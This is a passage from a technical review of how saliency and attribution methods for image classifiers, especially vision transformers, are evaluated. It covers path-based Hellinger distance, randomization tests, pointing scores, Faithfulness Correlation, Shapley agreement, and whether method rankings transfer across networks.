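A heatmap adds up all the attribution that reaches a pixel, regardless of which neurons it passed through. Suppose a pixel connects to the output through two neurons. The trained model sends 80% of the attribution through the first neuron, and a randomized model sends 20% through it. The two heatmaps are identical because all the attribution reaches the same pixel in both models.

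*Playing the Network Backward* proposes comparing the paths themselves. Its games already assign a probability to every path from the output to the pixels. If these probabilities are $P(\zeta)$ in one model and $Q(\zeta)$ in the other, the Hellinger distance is

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{P(\zeta)\,Q(\zeta)}}.$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when the models share no path. In the example it is $\sqrt{1-(0.4+0.4)}=0.45$. A real network has too many paths to enumerate, but the sum factorizes by layer, so one backward pass computes it exactly.

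The distance rose as soon as the first layer was randomized, then levelled off near 0.96, the value for two independently randomized copies of ViT-B/16. It doesn't reach 1 because some paths stop early in both copies. So the Routing Game's paths changed almost completely while its heatmaps stayed noticeably similar. Across images, the distance was also nearly unrelated to how much the heatmap changed.

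However, the distance can be large even when the model's function has not changed. If the two neurons in the model with the 80% path are swapped together with all their connections, the network computes the same function, but the distance between the two versions is 0.45 because the formula identifies paths by the neurons' positions. In the Routing Game, two photographs of the same class had an average distance of 0.79 within the same trained ViT-B/16, compared with 0.88 for photographs of different classes.

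The distance can show where sensitivity to the weights is lost between the paths and the pixels. As the paper acknowledges, it can't make up for a heatmap that fails the ordinary test, because the heatmap is what the user sees. The experiments apply the distance only to the paper's two games, not to DAVE.

### Two overlapping benchmarks

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with 14 other attribution methods on ten networks, two of them convolutional. *Does Explainability Transfer?* tested 13 methods on eight of those networks, using five kinds of measure. Neither study included DAVE.

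The two studies share a first author and most of their pointing scores, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The HiLRP comparison reports a sample of 100 images, and the second study reports 1,000. However, all 22 of the second study's pointing scores on MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, which is very unlikely with 1,000 images but expected with 50. With 50 images, a score of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04.

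HiLRP has the highest average pointing score on the eight transformers, 0.91. Nishankar and colleagues also credit it with the smallest spread between models, but in their own table its scores range from 0.70 to 0.98, while LIME's range only from 0.80 to 0.90.

#### A blob in the centre

The most useful control in the HiLRP study is a fixed Gaussian blob, brightest in the middle of the frame, that does not depend on the image. Nishankar and colleagues report that it saturates the pointing game because the objects in their images are mostly large and centred. It also had the best scores on two measures that use the whole map, average precision and intersection over union.

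A method that beats a random pixel in such tests may therefore only reflect where photographers tend to place objects. The blob would also have a perfect Max-Sensitivity of zero, but it would fail the randomization test because its map doesn't change when the model's weights are randomized.

#### Faithfulness Correlation

Faithfulness Correlation is the correlation between the total score of the removed pixels and the change in the output. In the HiLRP study, its average was between −0.072 and 0.085 for all 118 combinations of model and method, while scores for single images typically varied by 0.23. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found no statistically significant difference between methods on this measure ($p=0.57$).

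Nishankar and colleagues attribute the near-zero averages to the architecture, arguing that modern transformers are so robust to masking that removing important pixels barely changes the logit. But ResNet-50, a convolutional network, has averages just as close to zero. The benchmark settings are a simpler explanation. The second benchmark removed 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image, and did so only 20 times per image. A correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23, which matches the observed variation.

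The finding is a good reason to distrust small differences on this measure under common settings, such as the differences between FocusViT and its competitors. It doesn't show that the measure is useless in general, since Covert and colleagues obtained correlations of about 0.7 when they removed whole patches and used a classifier fine-tuned on partial images.

#### Agreement with Shapley values

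Nishankar and colleagues propose comparing attribution maps with Shapley values instead. They divide each image into segments, estimate each segment's Shapley value from 64 random orderings of the segments, and compute the rank correlation between these values and the map. The table gives averages over 50 images, with 95% intervals of about ±0.06.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
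| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Plain gradient | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

This test separates methods that Faithfulness Correlation could not separate. HiLRP's lead over Grad-CAM is clear only on EfficientViT, and the table includes no plain vision transformer. The reference also depends on what replaces a hidden segment. Methods that also work by hiding regions, such as KernelSHAP, would have a built-in advantage.

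### Do rankings transfer between models?

*Does Explainability Transfer?* ranked attribution methods by pointing score on each network and correlated the rankings between networks. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 is expected by chance, so a method's rank on one network only weakly predicts its rank on another. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was only 0.17.

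Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately, dropped from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16, below the score of a random pixel. Its weights divide by a sum of higher-order derivatives, and the paper argues that global attention can push this sum toward zero. The instability measurements fit this explanation. On 100 images, Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 had a median Max-Sensitivity of 2.0, a mean of 18.1 and a maximum of 523. The mean is much higher than the median mostly because a few images had very high values.

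Ordinary Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. The HiLRP paper attributes the failure to a missing spatial feature map, but the transfer benchmark found a 7×7 map, as in Swin, with much flatter features. Flat features are the more convincing explanation because it is based on a measurement.

Stability scores also depend on the implementation and the choice of layer. Grad-CAM's Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 with one combination and 0.27 with another, a sevenfold change that is larger than most differences between methods.

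With only eight networks, few differences are statistically significant. Follow-up comparisons between the best-ranked method on each measure and the others showed that SmoothGrad clearly beat the plain gradient and Input×Gradient in the pointing game, and that RISE was clearly more stable than LIME and GradientSHAP (a relative of Expected Gradients).

SmoothGrad's results are relevant to DAVE because they suggest that averaging over noise helps more than Wróbel and colleagues' grid test implies. On ViT-B/16, SmoothGrad raised the share of attribution inside the object's outline from 0.30 for the plain gradient to 0.40, where a uniform map would score 0.18. These scores use absolute values, whereas Wróbel and colleagues count only positive values, which may explain some of the disagreement.

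### When the tests disagree

The table shows three tests of ViT-B/16. The first two columns come from *Does Explainability Transfer?* and the last from *Playing the Network Backward*, which used different trained weights and settings.

| Method | Pointing score (higher is better) | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) | Rank correlation after randomization (near zero is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
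| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 2.69 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.010 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 1.11 | 0.272 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.124 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.120 |
| LIME | 0.87 | 1.68 | 0.248 |

A different method ranks first on each test. LIME locates objects best but is the second least stable. Rollout is by far the most stable but barely locates objects. The plain gradient depends most clearly on the model's weights but is the least stable. SmoothGrad has the best average rank across the three tests, but that average has no clear meaning because the tests measure different properties.

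Studies can rank methods differently even on the same property. SmoothGrad is more stable than AttnLRP in this table, but less stable in *Playing the Network Backward* (0.60 against 0.46 for AttnLRP). *Playing the Network Backward* tuned both methods for localization and took the maximum over 50 noisy copies instead of three.

Failing one of these tests is usually more informative than passing it. If a map barely changes when the model's weights are randomized, it is not a reliable guide to what the model has learned, however well it outlines the object. If it changes completely under noise that doesn't affect the prediction, its fine details are unreliable for that image, although the average map over many noisy copies may still be informative. A good pointing score doesn't show that a map reflects what the model has learned or that its fine details are reliable, because a blob at the center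 of the image can also score well.

Someone who wants to know whether a bird classifier used the beak or the wing can test this on their own model. They can shift the photograph by a few pixels to see whether the beak still scores higher, then repeat the attribution with randomized weights. If the beak scores higher in both the trained and randomized models, the preference probably comes from the image or the attribution method. If it scores higher only in the trained model, they can cover the beak and then the wing, using more than one kind of fill, to test whether the prediction depends on the beak.
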